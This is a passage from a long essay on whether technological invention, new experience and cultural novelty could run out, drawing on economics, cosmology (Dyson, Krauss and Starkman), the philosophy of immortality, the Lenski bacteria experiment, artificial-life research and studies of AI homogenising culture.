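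*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also says that automation could outweigh the rising difficulty of research, but leaves open whether it will. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research when growth isn't steady as an open problem. This matters because most of the historical data come from economies that grew by a few percent a year, and growth in an explosion would be much faster.

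Even if automation works, that won't show that invention is endless. If it produced three centuries of progress in a decade, we would reach any limit sooner. Ord says that explosive growth could easily be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In some models AI capability reaches infinity by a finite date, but he thinks something would probably stop the real process before then. Growth of that kind requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Slower growth, such as exponential growth, doesn't require this. In a model it can also continue without limit, but it never reaches infinity.

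Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how Theodore Modis, a critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Modis at least knew that the figure couldn't pass 100%, while nobody knows of a comparable maximum for technology as a whole.

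Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether technology will stagnate, grow steadily or explode depend largely on people's philosophies of history. That seems right for very long-run forecasts. But the stagnation they describe comes from bottlenecks, which a later invention might remove. Technological maturity is a stronger claim because it rules out later inventions.

### More combinations than anyone can test

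The economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* gives a reason to expect invention to continue. It treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, like hybrid plants bred from existing varieties. Each successful combination can then be used to make others. The possible combinations multiply so quickly that society's capacity to test them becomes the limit on growth.

A hundred ideas can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different sets, and a civilisation that tested a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. By then it would have found new ideas to add, and each new idea doubles the number of sets.

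But this doesn't show how good the combinations are. Suppose their values vary at random and testing a combination reveals its value. On average, a million tests would produce about 14 records, each better than every earlier result, and a trillion tests would produce about 28. Whether the later records matter depends on how the values are distributed.

If no combination can be worth more than 100, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the best result from a million tests will typically be about 0.0001 below the maximum. Later tests would still set new records, but the improvements would be too small to notice.

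Now suppose the value of a combination has no maximum. One combination in a hundred is worth at least 10, one in ten thousand at least 100, and so on. Every hundredfold increase in testing then raises the best result about tenfold, so important inventions never run out as long as testing keeps expanding. Weitzman's count of combinations is the same in both cases.

The model with a maximum is right for any single task that has a physical limit, such as turning sunlight into electricity. For important inventions to continue without end, combinations would have to keep creating new kinds of task. This has happened before, as when computers created the need for search engines.

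Bloom and colleagues considered whether every product line might eventually run out of improvements while people keep opening new lines, from steam power to gene editing. Research productivity for the economy as a whole would then hold steady, but it has fallen 41-fold. They acknowledge that discovering new products might still be as easy as ever if the extra researchers are all improving old ones. They think this unlikely, and they know of no growth model that would produce it while the population was growing.

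*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) adds AI to a model in which innovators combine existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas should be. Automation changes both the cost of research and its chance of success, and in one version of the model it always leads innovators to combine more distant ideas. But on the model's path of steady growth, every innovation multiplies knowledge by the same factor. The model can't be evidence that big innovations will continue, because it assumes that they do.

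So far, AI seems to be making research more plentiful and slightly narrower. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), scientists who do AI-augmented work publish about three times as many papers, but AI adoption shrinks the range of research topics by 4.63%. Work moves towards areas that already have the most data. This pattern is closer to endless minor variation than to what Weitzman had in mind, though it could change as AI systems improve.

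### Popper and Deutsch

Karl Popper argues in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can scientifically predict the future course of history. He reasons that history depends heavily on what people come to know, and that nobody can say today what people will first discover tomorrow, because then they would know it already.

Popper's argument doesn't show that discovery is endless, because discoveries can be unpredictable and still finite in number. If you have a sealed box of a hundred letters, you can't predict what is in the next one you open, but you know there are only a hundred. His argument also applies much less to a society that has stopped learning, since new knowledge would no longer change its history.

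It does, however, count against Hanson's confidence. The claim that future physics will hardly ever matter is a prediction about knowledge nobody has yet. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson suggested that most of the grand underlying principles of physics were firmly established. Over the next eleven years, physicists discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and published the first papers on quantum theory and relativity.

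Hanson could reply that physicists in 1894 didn't know what kept the Sun hot, while today's great unsolved problems mostly concern places engineers can avoid, such as the insides of black holes. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises, but it doesn't rule them out.

David Deutsch, a physicist who admires Popper, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* and claims that there is no limit to how much people can explain. In his view, every solution exposes new problems, and people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid if they have the right knowledge. He doesn't think progress is automatic, because a society can suppress the criticism that produces it.

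Invention might come to an end even if explanation doesn't. Deutsch accepts that the laws of nature forbid some things, so there is a limit to how well any machine can perform. Unlimited knowledge would help people approach that limit but wouldn't raise it.

Mathematics is the best case for unlimited discovery. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can prove every truth of basic arithmetic, so mathematicians can't finish the subject with one fixed set of rules. But even the multiplication table contains infinitely many truths, almost all of which nobody will ever write down. Deutsch's argument requires an endless supply of truths worth knowing, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that one exists.

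Deutsch's better reply is that new explanations change what people want to do. People wanted to edit genes only after biologists had discovered what genes were. If people keep finding new purposes as they understand more, the list of jobs has no end, and important invention may never end either. This might be true, but Deutsch's evidence comes from a few centuries of unusually fast progress, which could also be the steep part of an S-curve that later levels off.

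### Upheavals after the last invention

MacAskill thinks technological maturity would also bring other kinds of stability. Leaders with highly advanced AI could forecast better, make fewer mistakes, and foresee and manage floods and diseases. But he counts conquest and pressure from rivals as separate sources of change, which technological maturity doesn't remove.

The end of invention might even make war a permanent danger. MacAskill notes that earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary because someone eventually invented a way past them. Once technology reached maturity, that process would stop, and whichever of attack or defence had the advantage would keep it. If attack had the advantage, no one could invent a new defence to reverse it, and states might go on conquering each other with the same weapons indefinitely.

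Old inventions could also cause new disruption. A mature society might ban some technologies it knows how to build, as Japan once suppressed guns, and lifting a ban could upset the balance of power as much as a new discovery would. In a civilisation spread across the galaxy, news of the final invention would take tens of thousands of years to reach the furthest settlements, so technological change would continue there long after it had ended at the centre.

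Such a society also couldn't be certain that invention had ended. Suppose it has discovered nothing important for 10,000 years and has no other evidence about what remains to be discovered. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives roughly even odds of at least one important discovery in the next 10,000 years. A well-tested theory of what physics permits would lower those odds. But a government that had stopped preparing for new weapons because it believed none were left to invent would be vulnerable if someone invented one.

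## Can new experience and culture run out?

A society that had finished inventing could still write songs, make friends and prove theorems. But it would have to store its songs and its memories of friends in something physical, and a finite amount of matter can take only a limited number of forms.

### When a finite memory must repeat itself

A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, each state determines the next, so within 2ⁿ steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence forever. Any digital minds running on it would have the same thoughts again, and they couldn't notice, because a memory of the previous round would make the state different.

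A finite memory could take an extremely long time to run out of new states. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2008) assumes that a human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that each can store at most 6 bits. By that estimate, a memory of 10¹⁵ bits holds a little more than one brain. It has about 10^(3 × 10¹⁴) possible states, a number with 300 trillion digits. A machine that visited 10⁵⁰ states a second for 10¹⁰⁰ years would visit about 3 × 10¹⁵⁷ states. That would exhaust a memory of 523 bits, which holds about 65 characters of plain text, but would cover only a negligible fraction of the states of a 10¹⁵-bit memory.

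A deterministic system can repeat before it has visited every state. With a randomly chosen rule, it would typically repeat after about the square root of the number of states, which here is still around 10^(1.5 × 10¹⁴) steps. But a badly chosen rule can make it loop at once, as a traffic light does. The size of the memory limits how long a society could go without repeating itself, but the society may repeat much sooner.

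Most of these states also differ only in ways nobody would care about, such as one changed letter in a novel stored on the library's computer.

### Dyson's plan for endless experience

"For ever" is longer than 10¹⁰⁰ years, so the physical limit still matters in principle. In *Time without end* (1979), Freeman Dyson asked whether life in an expanding, cooling universe could have infinitely many experiences on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure, not its material, and that a copy built for a lower temperature would have the same experiences at a speed proportional to its temperature. At half the temperature, a moment of experience would take twice as long and use half the energy, so the creature would need a quarter of the power.

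As the creature cools, the power it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, while the heat it produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, it can't get rid of its waste heat. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping while its radiator goes on cooling.

If a society's temperature falls with time as t^(−p), and the fraction of time it spends awake falls in the same proportion, it accumulates experience at a rate proportional to t^(−2p) and uses energy at a rate proportional to t^(−3p). Total experience is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if p is above 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which meets both conditions, though ten times as much experience then takes 10,000 times as long. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun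 gives off in a few hours.

Infinite time wouldn't bring infinite novelty if memory stayed the same size. Dyson called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory" and suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The memory's capacity would grow as the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in the universe's age would add the same number of bits. That is very slow, but the number of possible states would grow as a power of time. With enough such angles, the number of states would exceed the number of moments anyone had lived through, and nothing would force the society to repeat itself. Dyson hoped the physical world would prove as inexhaustible as mathematics is under Gödel's theorem.

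Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that endless life is impossible. They argue that however the universe expands, a civilisation can only ever collect a finite amount of matter and energy, so its memory must be finite too. It would have to erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasing a bit takes an amount of energy roughly proportional to the temperature. A computer that never erased anything could in principle run on almost no energy, but it could perform only finitely many distinct computations. They allow that such an existence might be a kind of nirvana, but they don't think it makes sense to call it life.

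They also argue against hibernation. A sleeping civilisation needs an alarm clock, and any clock built from a finite number of particles will eventually fail, with nobody awake to mend it.

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson conceded this for digital life but thought that analogue life could escape. A digital system of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. Once it cools far enough below that gap, it freezes and can no longer process anything. His example of analogue life, from a novel by Fred Hoyle, is a living cloud of dust grains that expands as it cools, giving each grain more and more available states. So even on Dyson's account, digital minds would eventually have to take another form or die.

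The accelerating expansion of the universe is a more serious problem for Dyson. If the acceleration is due to a constant energy of empty space, space has a minimum temperature. On Krauss and Starkman's figures, this is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. In Dyson's scheme, the energy a creature needs for each moment falls towards zero as it cools. If it can't cool below a minimum temperature, each moment needs a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply is enough for only finitely many moments. The same supply could support at most about 10³² times as many moments as it would at human body temperature. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's later remarks and accepts that his scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

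Acceleration would also cut off a source of new information. Krauss and Starkman calculate that after a little over two trillion years, nobody here will be able to detect light from anything outside our local supercluster of galaxies. Dyson had expected new galaxies to keep coming into view forever. Astronomers would still have their archives, but they could make no new observations beyond the supercluster.

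Endless novelty is therefore probably impossible if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and it may be impossible even if the acceleration fades. But Krauss and Starkman put the limits they found more than 10⁵⁰ years away. If people run out of things that interest them, they will probably do so long before then.

### Williams's bored immortal

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that one person could run out of new experiences within a few centuries. In "The Makropulos Case" he discusses Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has taken an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for three hundred years. Nothing matters to her anymore, so she stops taking it and dies.

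Williams distinguishes conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire, such as wanting pain relief, matters to people only if they are going to go on living, and gives them no reason to live. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or raise a child, do give them a reason to stay alive. He argues that an immortal's categorical desires must either stay much the same or keep changing. If they stay the same, she will eventually satisfy them all and have no reason to continue. If they change completely, she has no reason now to look forward to the later life, because it will contain nothing she now cares about. According to Michael Hauskeller's summary in *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), Williams concludes that we would do better to die before we become indifferent to the world and to ourselves.

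A character could also change gradually. In *Immortal Curiosity*, Attila Tanyi and Karl Karlander (2013) consider an immortal who regularly decides whether to go on living. Each time, her desires might have developed from her earlier ones through reasoning she would accept, so she would always have something to look forward to. They reply on Williams's behalf that some character traits are too rigid to change like this, though they admit that nobody knows how rigid. They themselves object that Williams overlooks curiosity.

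John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, make a simpler objection. They think Williams pictures life as a library with a fixed number of books, when authors keep adding new ones. They quote Shelly Kagan, who anticipates this objection by imagining someone who has done mathematics for a million years, meets a problem he has never solved before, and doesn't care. Kagan thinks new books are not enough if their novelty can no longer hold a reader's attention.

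Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply, more convincingly, that many pleasures don't depend on novelty. People don't tire of water after drinking it for sixty years, or give up friendship because they have had friends before. They also mention projects directed at other people, such as curing diseases. Mature medicine might leave no diseases to cure, but people could still enjoy friendship.

This reply may show that an immortal need not get bored, but it gives little support to the view that society would keep changing. Someone who can enjoy the same meal, music and company for a million years does not need anything new. If everyone were like that, a completely repetitive society could still be happy.

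Other critics doubt that Williams has identified a general fact about people. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish boredom with a particular situation from habitual boredom, and argue that he hasn't shown that boredom must take over an immortal life. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, on which some people with unusual psychological traits might enjoy immortality, but no one has good reason to count on being one of them. That seems reasonable for humans as they are, but it matters less if people can edit their own psychology, or if a mind that tires of immortality can pause itself for a thousand years and try again.

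### Interest as learning

Kagan's mathematician suggests that something can be new without being interesting. Schmidhuber has a theory of the difference, in which an observer is always trying to store experience in fewer bits by finding patterns in it. The fewer bits the observer needs to store some data, given what he or she has learned so far, the more beautiful the data are to that observer. Their interest is the rate at which that number of bits is falling.

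On this definition, a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring. The darkness is already so easy to describe that L can hardly fall, and the noise has no pattern to find, so L never falls. Things between these extremes are interesting while an observer is still learning their pattern. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery in this sense because one short rule replaced a very long record of observations of falling objects and other things.

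This definition limits how much interest even an immortal can get from a fixed piece of data. L can't fall below zero, so the total interest that the data gives one observer, over all time, can't exceed the starting value of L. If you need 10 million bits to store an opera at first hearing, and 4 million once you know all its themes, the opera has given you 6 million bits of interest and none is left. A fixed collection of operas would run out in the same way, however slowly you went through it.

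Nearly all of the 10^(3 × 10¹⁴) possible states of a memory would look like static, because fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, whatever method of compression the observer uses. Patterned states are still extremely numerous, since about 10^(1.5 × 10¹⁴) can be described in half the bits. But they share patterns, and someone who has learned the style of a thousand operas learns very little from the next one in that style. The supply of new experience therefore depends on how many separate patterns there are to learn, and nobody knows how to count those.

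Schmidhuber's measure leaves out pleasures that don't come from learning, such as a hot bath on a cold day, so it doesn't contradict Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin. No one has tested how well it predicts people's interest over centuries. But it explains why a problem Kagan's mathematician has never seen could still bore him. If he can solve it with methods he already knows, he has almost nothing to learn from it.

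Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, came to a similar view in a series of essays on "fun theory" (2008–2009). He takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man living inside a computer alters himself to be passionate about carving table legs, then carves thousands of them. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor way to spend eternity because the carver has stopped learning anything important. Learning is fun, but it uses up the supply of fun because each insight is new only once. A mind that generalises quickly will use up the supply sooner, because it sees sooner that two puzzles are really the same.

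His solution is for minds to grow. Chimpanzees can't enjoy algebra, and he expects the supply of insights to grow much faster than the mind does. To show that new insights never run out, he points to the busy beaver problem, which asks for the longest that a computer program of a given length can run before it stops. No single method can answer this for every length, so progress will keep requiring new ideas. This is good evidence that mathematics has no end, but, like Gödel's theorem, it doesn't show that the later ideas would be worth having.

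Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. A society with advanced neurotechnology could abolish the feeling of boredom. The table-leg carver is never bored, yet many people would still call his life boring, and no change to his brain would meet their objection. Bostrom also notes that people make their biggest discoveries very early in life. Infants learn that objects persist and that other people have minds, and few adults learn anything as important in their working lives. If life stays interesting only while discoveries are that big, most people's lives stop being interesting before they start school. Most people still find life worth living, so a slow decline in the size of discoveries may not matter as much as Kagan fears.

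### Growing, forgetting and newcomers

Whether new experience runs out depends on the mind as well as on how much there is to experience. A mind of fixed size that remembers everything would run out of things that interest it soonest. Changing the mind helps in some cases, but the drawbacks vary greatly.

If a mind has to keep growing in proportion to its present size to avoid boredom, it will soon run out of matter. Yudkowsky worried about this, and the arithmetic supports him. A mind that starts with 10¹⁵ bits and grows by 1% a year would reach 10⁷⁰ bits, about one for every atom in the galaxy, after some 12,700 years. If it needed only another 10¹⁵ bits each century, it would take about 10⁵⁷ years to reach the same size, long after the stars had gone dark. These figures are illustrative, and the right rate of growth is unknown.

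Forgetting takes far fewer resources. A reader with a million novels who reads one a day will finish in about 2,700 years. If she forgets each novel within 2,000 years, every one will be new to her when she reads it again. A digital mind could forget more thoroughly by restoring an old backup of itself. By Schmidhuber's measure, the books are then as interesting as they were the first time, because L has gone back up.

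A reader who forgets her books can't build on what she has read. If a whole society renewed its interest by forgetting, its members could be fascinated every day while its culture repeated itself. Williams might add that a reader who has forgotten her projects as well as her books is no longer the same person.

Newcomers can experience existing culture for the first time without anyone having to lose their memories. In a society of a billion members who each live for a thousand years and are then replaced, about a million people a year would hear Mozart for the first time. The number would be much smaller if the newcomers were copies of adult digital minds, since a copy remembers everything the original has heard.

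Newcomers can also contribute things that forgetting can't. A person with a different character may write a different book, and a friendship between two strangers is new to both. Even so, their books might all be variations on what is in the archive. Researchers can use simulations of evolving systems to measure directly whether a population that keeps replacing and altering its members goes on producing new kinds of things.

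### Is novelty good in itself?

If a society could keep everyone happily absorbed in a culture that had stopped changing, whether anything was missing would depend on whether novelty has value in itself or only for those who experience it.

On one view, novelty is good only for its effects on people, such as satisfying their curiosity, relieving their boredom or helping them learn. A machine printing random letters in a sealed room would produce new pages without making the world any better. If this view is right, a reader who has forgotten a novel loses nothing by rereading it. Likewise, a society that relived its best century over and over, with everyone's memory wiped at the end of each run, would be no worse off in the thousandth run than in the first, unless the wiping harmed its members by cutting short their plans and friendships.

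The opposite view is that variety makes the world better even if nobody experiences the difference. In his *Theodicy*, Leibniz asks whether it would be reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil and nothing else. If two planets were so far apart that their people would never meet, many people would still think it better for the planets to have different histories than identical ones, down to the last poem, even if everyone were equally well off either way. Dyson seems to share this attitude. He hopes for a constantly expanding domain of life and memory, and admits that in this hope he is mixing knowledge with values.

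The random letters show that novelty alone can't be enough. But a defender of variety can reply that the variety has to be among good things, just as Leibniz's reader wants other poets and not pages of misprints. The first side can answer that the example of the two planets is misleading, because we imagine looking at both from outside, where the repetition would bore us, but nobody in the example is in that position. This reply has some force, because it explains the intuition without assuming that variety is valuable in itself. The explanation is incomplete, though, since people often want rare species and languages to survive even if they never expect to encounter them.

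Why the society's members valued novelty would affect how they used their resources. If they thought novelty was good only when it benefited someone, they could decide that forgetting old art was an adequate substitute for making new art and took fewer resources, and so stop making it. If they valued variety in itself, they would have a reason to keep making new things even when everyone was already content.

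## Do evolving systems keep producing novelty or level off?

A society that wanted endless novelty might still fail to produce it. To study what keeps novelty going, biologists and computer scientists have let populations of bacteria and simulated creatures evolve for thousands of generations or more and checked whether anything new still appears. These populations are very unlike superhuman minds, but researchers can measure what they do.

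A toy calculation shows why open-endedness depends on fecundity, or how many new things each new thing leads to. Suppose each invention leads on average to r more. If r is 0.9, one invention leads to an expected 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r), or ten, including the first. If r is 0.99, the total is a hundred. The expected total has no limit only if r is at least 1. If each invention led on average to even slightly fewer than one more, a society would eventually stop inventing, unless ideas kept arriving from elsewhere.

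### Bacteria in an unchanging flask

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants. They define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates in that competition.

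Since the food and temperature hardly change, one might expect the bacteria to run out of improvements. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

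with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4431)

without a ceiling: w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves slow down, but the first has a ceiling of 1.7007, while the second, a power law, rises forever. The power law fitted better. When the researchers fitted the curves to only early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later gains accurately, while the ceiling curve underestimated them.

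Lenski and colleagues then ran the experiment for another 10,000 generations and held more than 1,100 new contests, using nine of the twelve populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the ceiling curve 1.3%. According to the ceiling curve, the bacteria at generation 40,000 could gain only another 4.3%, however long they evolved, although the measurements aren't precise enough to show that the 5.1% gain exceeded that limit.

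Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data from the first 50,000 generations. The power law still fit slightly better, explaining 70.1% of the variation against 68.2% for the other curve. The gap is small partly because they compared the curves with data from each population separately, and neither curve accounts for differences between populations. The pattern also isn't limited to Lenski's experiment. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, found that a power-law model predicted how several species, including a yeast, adapt.

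Beating one curve with a ceiling doesn't rule out every ceiling. A curve that levelled off at a fitness of 3 could look like the power law for centuries. Even if the power law is exactly right, improvement becomes extremely slow:

| Fitness relative to ancestor | Generations needed | Time at the laboratory's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 286,000 | 118 years |
| 3 | 20 million | 8,400 years |
| 4 | 420 million | 174,000 years |

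If a society of digital minds followed the same law, running a million times faster would make it only about 3.7 times as fit at any given date as it would have been at the original speed. There is no strong reason to expect the same law, since superhuman minds would look for improvements deliberately, while bacteria depend on lucky mutations. The experiment mainly shows that a system can keep improving without end, but so slowly that it has practically stopped.

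Gains in fitness are also different from novelty. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that these gains are relative to a competitor. She imagines an environment with room for two million individuals, where a strain that is 70% fitter replaces its ancestor. Once the ancestor is gone, each individual leaves one descendant on average, as before. In a crowded society, minds could likewise keep getting better at displacing their predecessors while the population and its standard of living stayed the same.

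The most striking novelty in Lenski's flasks was that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat citrate, which had always been in the liquid but which the ancestor couldn't use as food there. This change hardly shows up in the fitness curves. Lenski and colleagues had to leave that population out of their comparison because their standard contests no longer worked for it.

### Counting novelty in artificial worlds

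A measure that copes better with new kinds of things comes from artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike systems, often inside computers. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to every component of an evolving system, such as each genotype or each family of species. The counter goes up by one for every unit of time the component exists. They then follow three statistics:

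- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all their counters divided by diversity.
- New activity is the contribution, per component, of those that have only just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful and not merely lucky.

A "neutral shadow" runs beside each simulation to measure how long luck alone can preserve a component. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same moments, but it picks at random which individuals reproduce and which die.

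They tested this method on Echo, a simulation by John Holland in which creatures gather resources and fight, trade and mate with each other. They also tested it on two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other covering 3,358 families of marine animals.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadows, and Echo with extreme mutation rates |
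| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never reached class 3 under any of the parameter settings tested. It could keep producing useful new genotypes, but only while losing old ones at a similar rate. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system then in existence could reach class 3, and they said that building one that could was among the highest priorities in their field.

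The fossil result is less secure than the table suggests. Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that recent rocks are easier to study than old ones, so diversity would seem to rise even if it hadn't. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a component before counting, so they might miss something of an entirely new kind.

Their definition of "unbounded" is stricter than the everyday one. A quantity qualifies only if its record high keeps growing at least in proportion to time. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria would fail this test under the power law, even though it would keep rising without limit. If the quantity is diversity, nothing made of atoms could pass the test forever, because the Earth has a limited number of them. The fossils can show that life went on diversifying for more than half a billion years without reaching its limit. This is encouraging for a society that starts far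 below its own limits, but it doesn't show what would happen near them.

### A simulation that passed the test

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon (2006) claims that his simulation, Geb, was the first artificial system to reach class 3 without continuing human help. Geb is a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one creature. Each creature has a small neural network that grows according to the creature's genes and takes input from the networks of nearby creatures. A creature can turn, move forward, and reproduce with or kill the creature in front of it.

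Channon did not build a measure of success into Geb. A creature does well if it reproduces and avoids being killed, so what works depends on what its neighbours are doing. In every run he examined, the first species to take over turned in circles while trying to fight and mate, and its members used each other's signals to keep moving. Their success created an opportunity for a second species, the "rebels", which had evolved to listen for those signals and turn to face the sender.

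In a typical Geb run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, useful genes kept appearing and old ones kept accumulating activity. Diversity stayed bounded because the world could hold at most 400 creatures. Geb qualified as class 3 because its mean activity kept rising. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this route to class 3 but never observed it.

Channon himself found two faults in the test. A shadow that runs for millions of steps drifts so far from the real simulation that comparing them means little. And a single gene that survives forever will push the mean up forever, even if nothing else lasts. Geb passed again when Channon reset the shadow to match the real run every thousand steps and also looked at the median, which one old gene can't distort.

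Passing the original test may not mean much. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley (1999) built a series of toy models to meet it and was so unimpressed by the ones he thought had succeeded that he concluded the test must be missing something. Channon replies that Maley's models didn't pass, because in one the shadow showed more new activity than the model did, and in the other it showed higher mean activity. But he admits that after the first few species, he could no longer work out what Geb's creatures were doing. The statistics are evidence that something useful keeps appearing in Geb, but nobody can identify it.

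Later, in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) asked whether the creatures become more complex. He measured complexity by the number of different genes a creature uses to build its brain. He varied the size of the world from 100 to 6,400 squares and the largest permitted brain from 20 to 160 neurons. Complexity seemed to level off when he raised only one of these limits. When he raised both, it kept growing, but only with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower.

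Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in both limits adds the same amount of complexity, so a billionfold increase would add only nine times that amount. Nobody knows whether the law holds so far outside the range Channon tested, or for any system other than Geb. If something similar held for a whole civilisation, an expanding society would gain less complexity from each new star than from the one before, and a society confined to one star would soon stop gaining any.

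### Why partly separate groups invent more

Human inventors copy good ideas from each other, which spreads them quickly but can leave everyone working on the same thing. *Collective minds* describes how Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this effect with groups of six people trying to discover virtual chemical compounds arranged in three levels. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that swapped members twice. The split groups got further up the levels.

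Suppose, for example, that the best invention needs the finished results of two lines of research. Six people who can all see each other's work may all join whichever line is ahead and finish only that one. If three separate pairs each choose a line at random, there is a 75% chance that they cover both. The pairs must still meet later, or nobody can combine the results.

According to *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, experimental groups that built up knowledge separately and then combined it made successful combinations that fully connected groups never found. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in scattered camps with occasional contact. They use 32 medicinal plants, but researchers found no individual who knew them all. Models suggest that an intermediate amount of contact is best, because too much makes everyone's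 solutions alike and too little prevents people from combining them.

In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, well-connected groups became more proficient but practised fewer skills. The change came suddenly, when people had about five connections each. A society could therefore seem most accomplished while its range of skills was shrinking. Larger populations kept more skills alive.

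Digital minds could be far more connected than any human group. If a million of them share every memory as soon as it forms, they count as one group in the illustration above, however many bodies or computers they use. But a short game played by six strangers is weak evidence about minds that understand the problem. A superhuman society could assign some of its members to the unpopular line of research, and one very large mind could pursue several lines of thought in isolation and compare them afterwards. The experiments suggest that separate searches help, but they don't show that separate people have to do the searching.

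### Do AI systems make everything alike?

Whether an AI system is open-ended depends on who is observing it, according to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024). The observer tries to predict what the system will produce next, and the system is open-ended to that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if products further in the future are harder to predict, however much the observer has learned so far. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history improves the predictions.

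This resembles Schmidhuber's account of interest as learning. Hughes and colleagues say that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers, so the culture of superhuman minds might be endlessly new to them but look like noise to any humans still around. Humans might also be astonished every day by a culture that the machines producing it could predict. The definition doesn't require novelty in every field, so a society could satisfy it by producing learnable new board games forever, even if it never wrote another song.

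Some researchers worry that today's language models are making culture less varied. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. Its best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time, which supposedly produced just two clusters of answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this example in several ways and found no support for the two clusters. They also object to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, because two poems about time will naturally be more alike than a poem about time and a poem about soup. Some extra similarity remained after their checks, but changing the prompt alone reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

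Similar answers matter more if people and AI systems keep learning from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this feedback, using "lock-in" more narrowly than elsewhere to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In the model, N agents update their beliefs about some quantity, and λ₁ and λ₂ represent how much humans and AI systems trust each other. The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1. The group's beliefs moved towards the truth when this value was 0.9, but the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1.

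A simplified version of the feedback shows why 1 is the threshold. Suppose a mistaken hint comes back after each round multiplied by g. If g is 0.9, the hint eventually counts as much as ten hints, which enough fresh evidence can outweigh. If g is 1.1, the hint comes back 117 times as strong after 50 rounds, and fresh evidence can't keep up. Large populations are at more risk unless trust falls as they grow. A million agents pass the threshold when both levels of trust are just over 0.001.

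These agents treat a repeated claim as new evidence. Superhuman minds might avoid this by tracking where each belief came from. That would be hard if most of them were copies trained on each other's work, because they might all have absorbed the same mistake before the tracking began.

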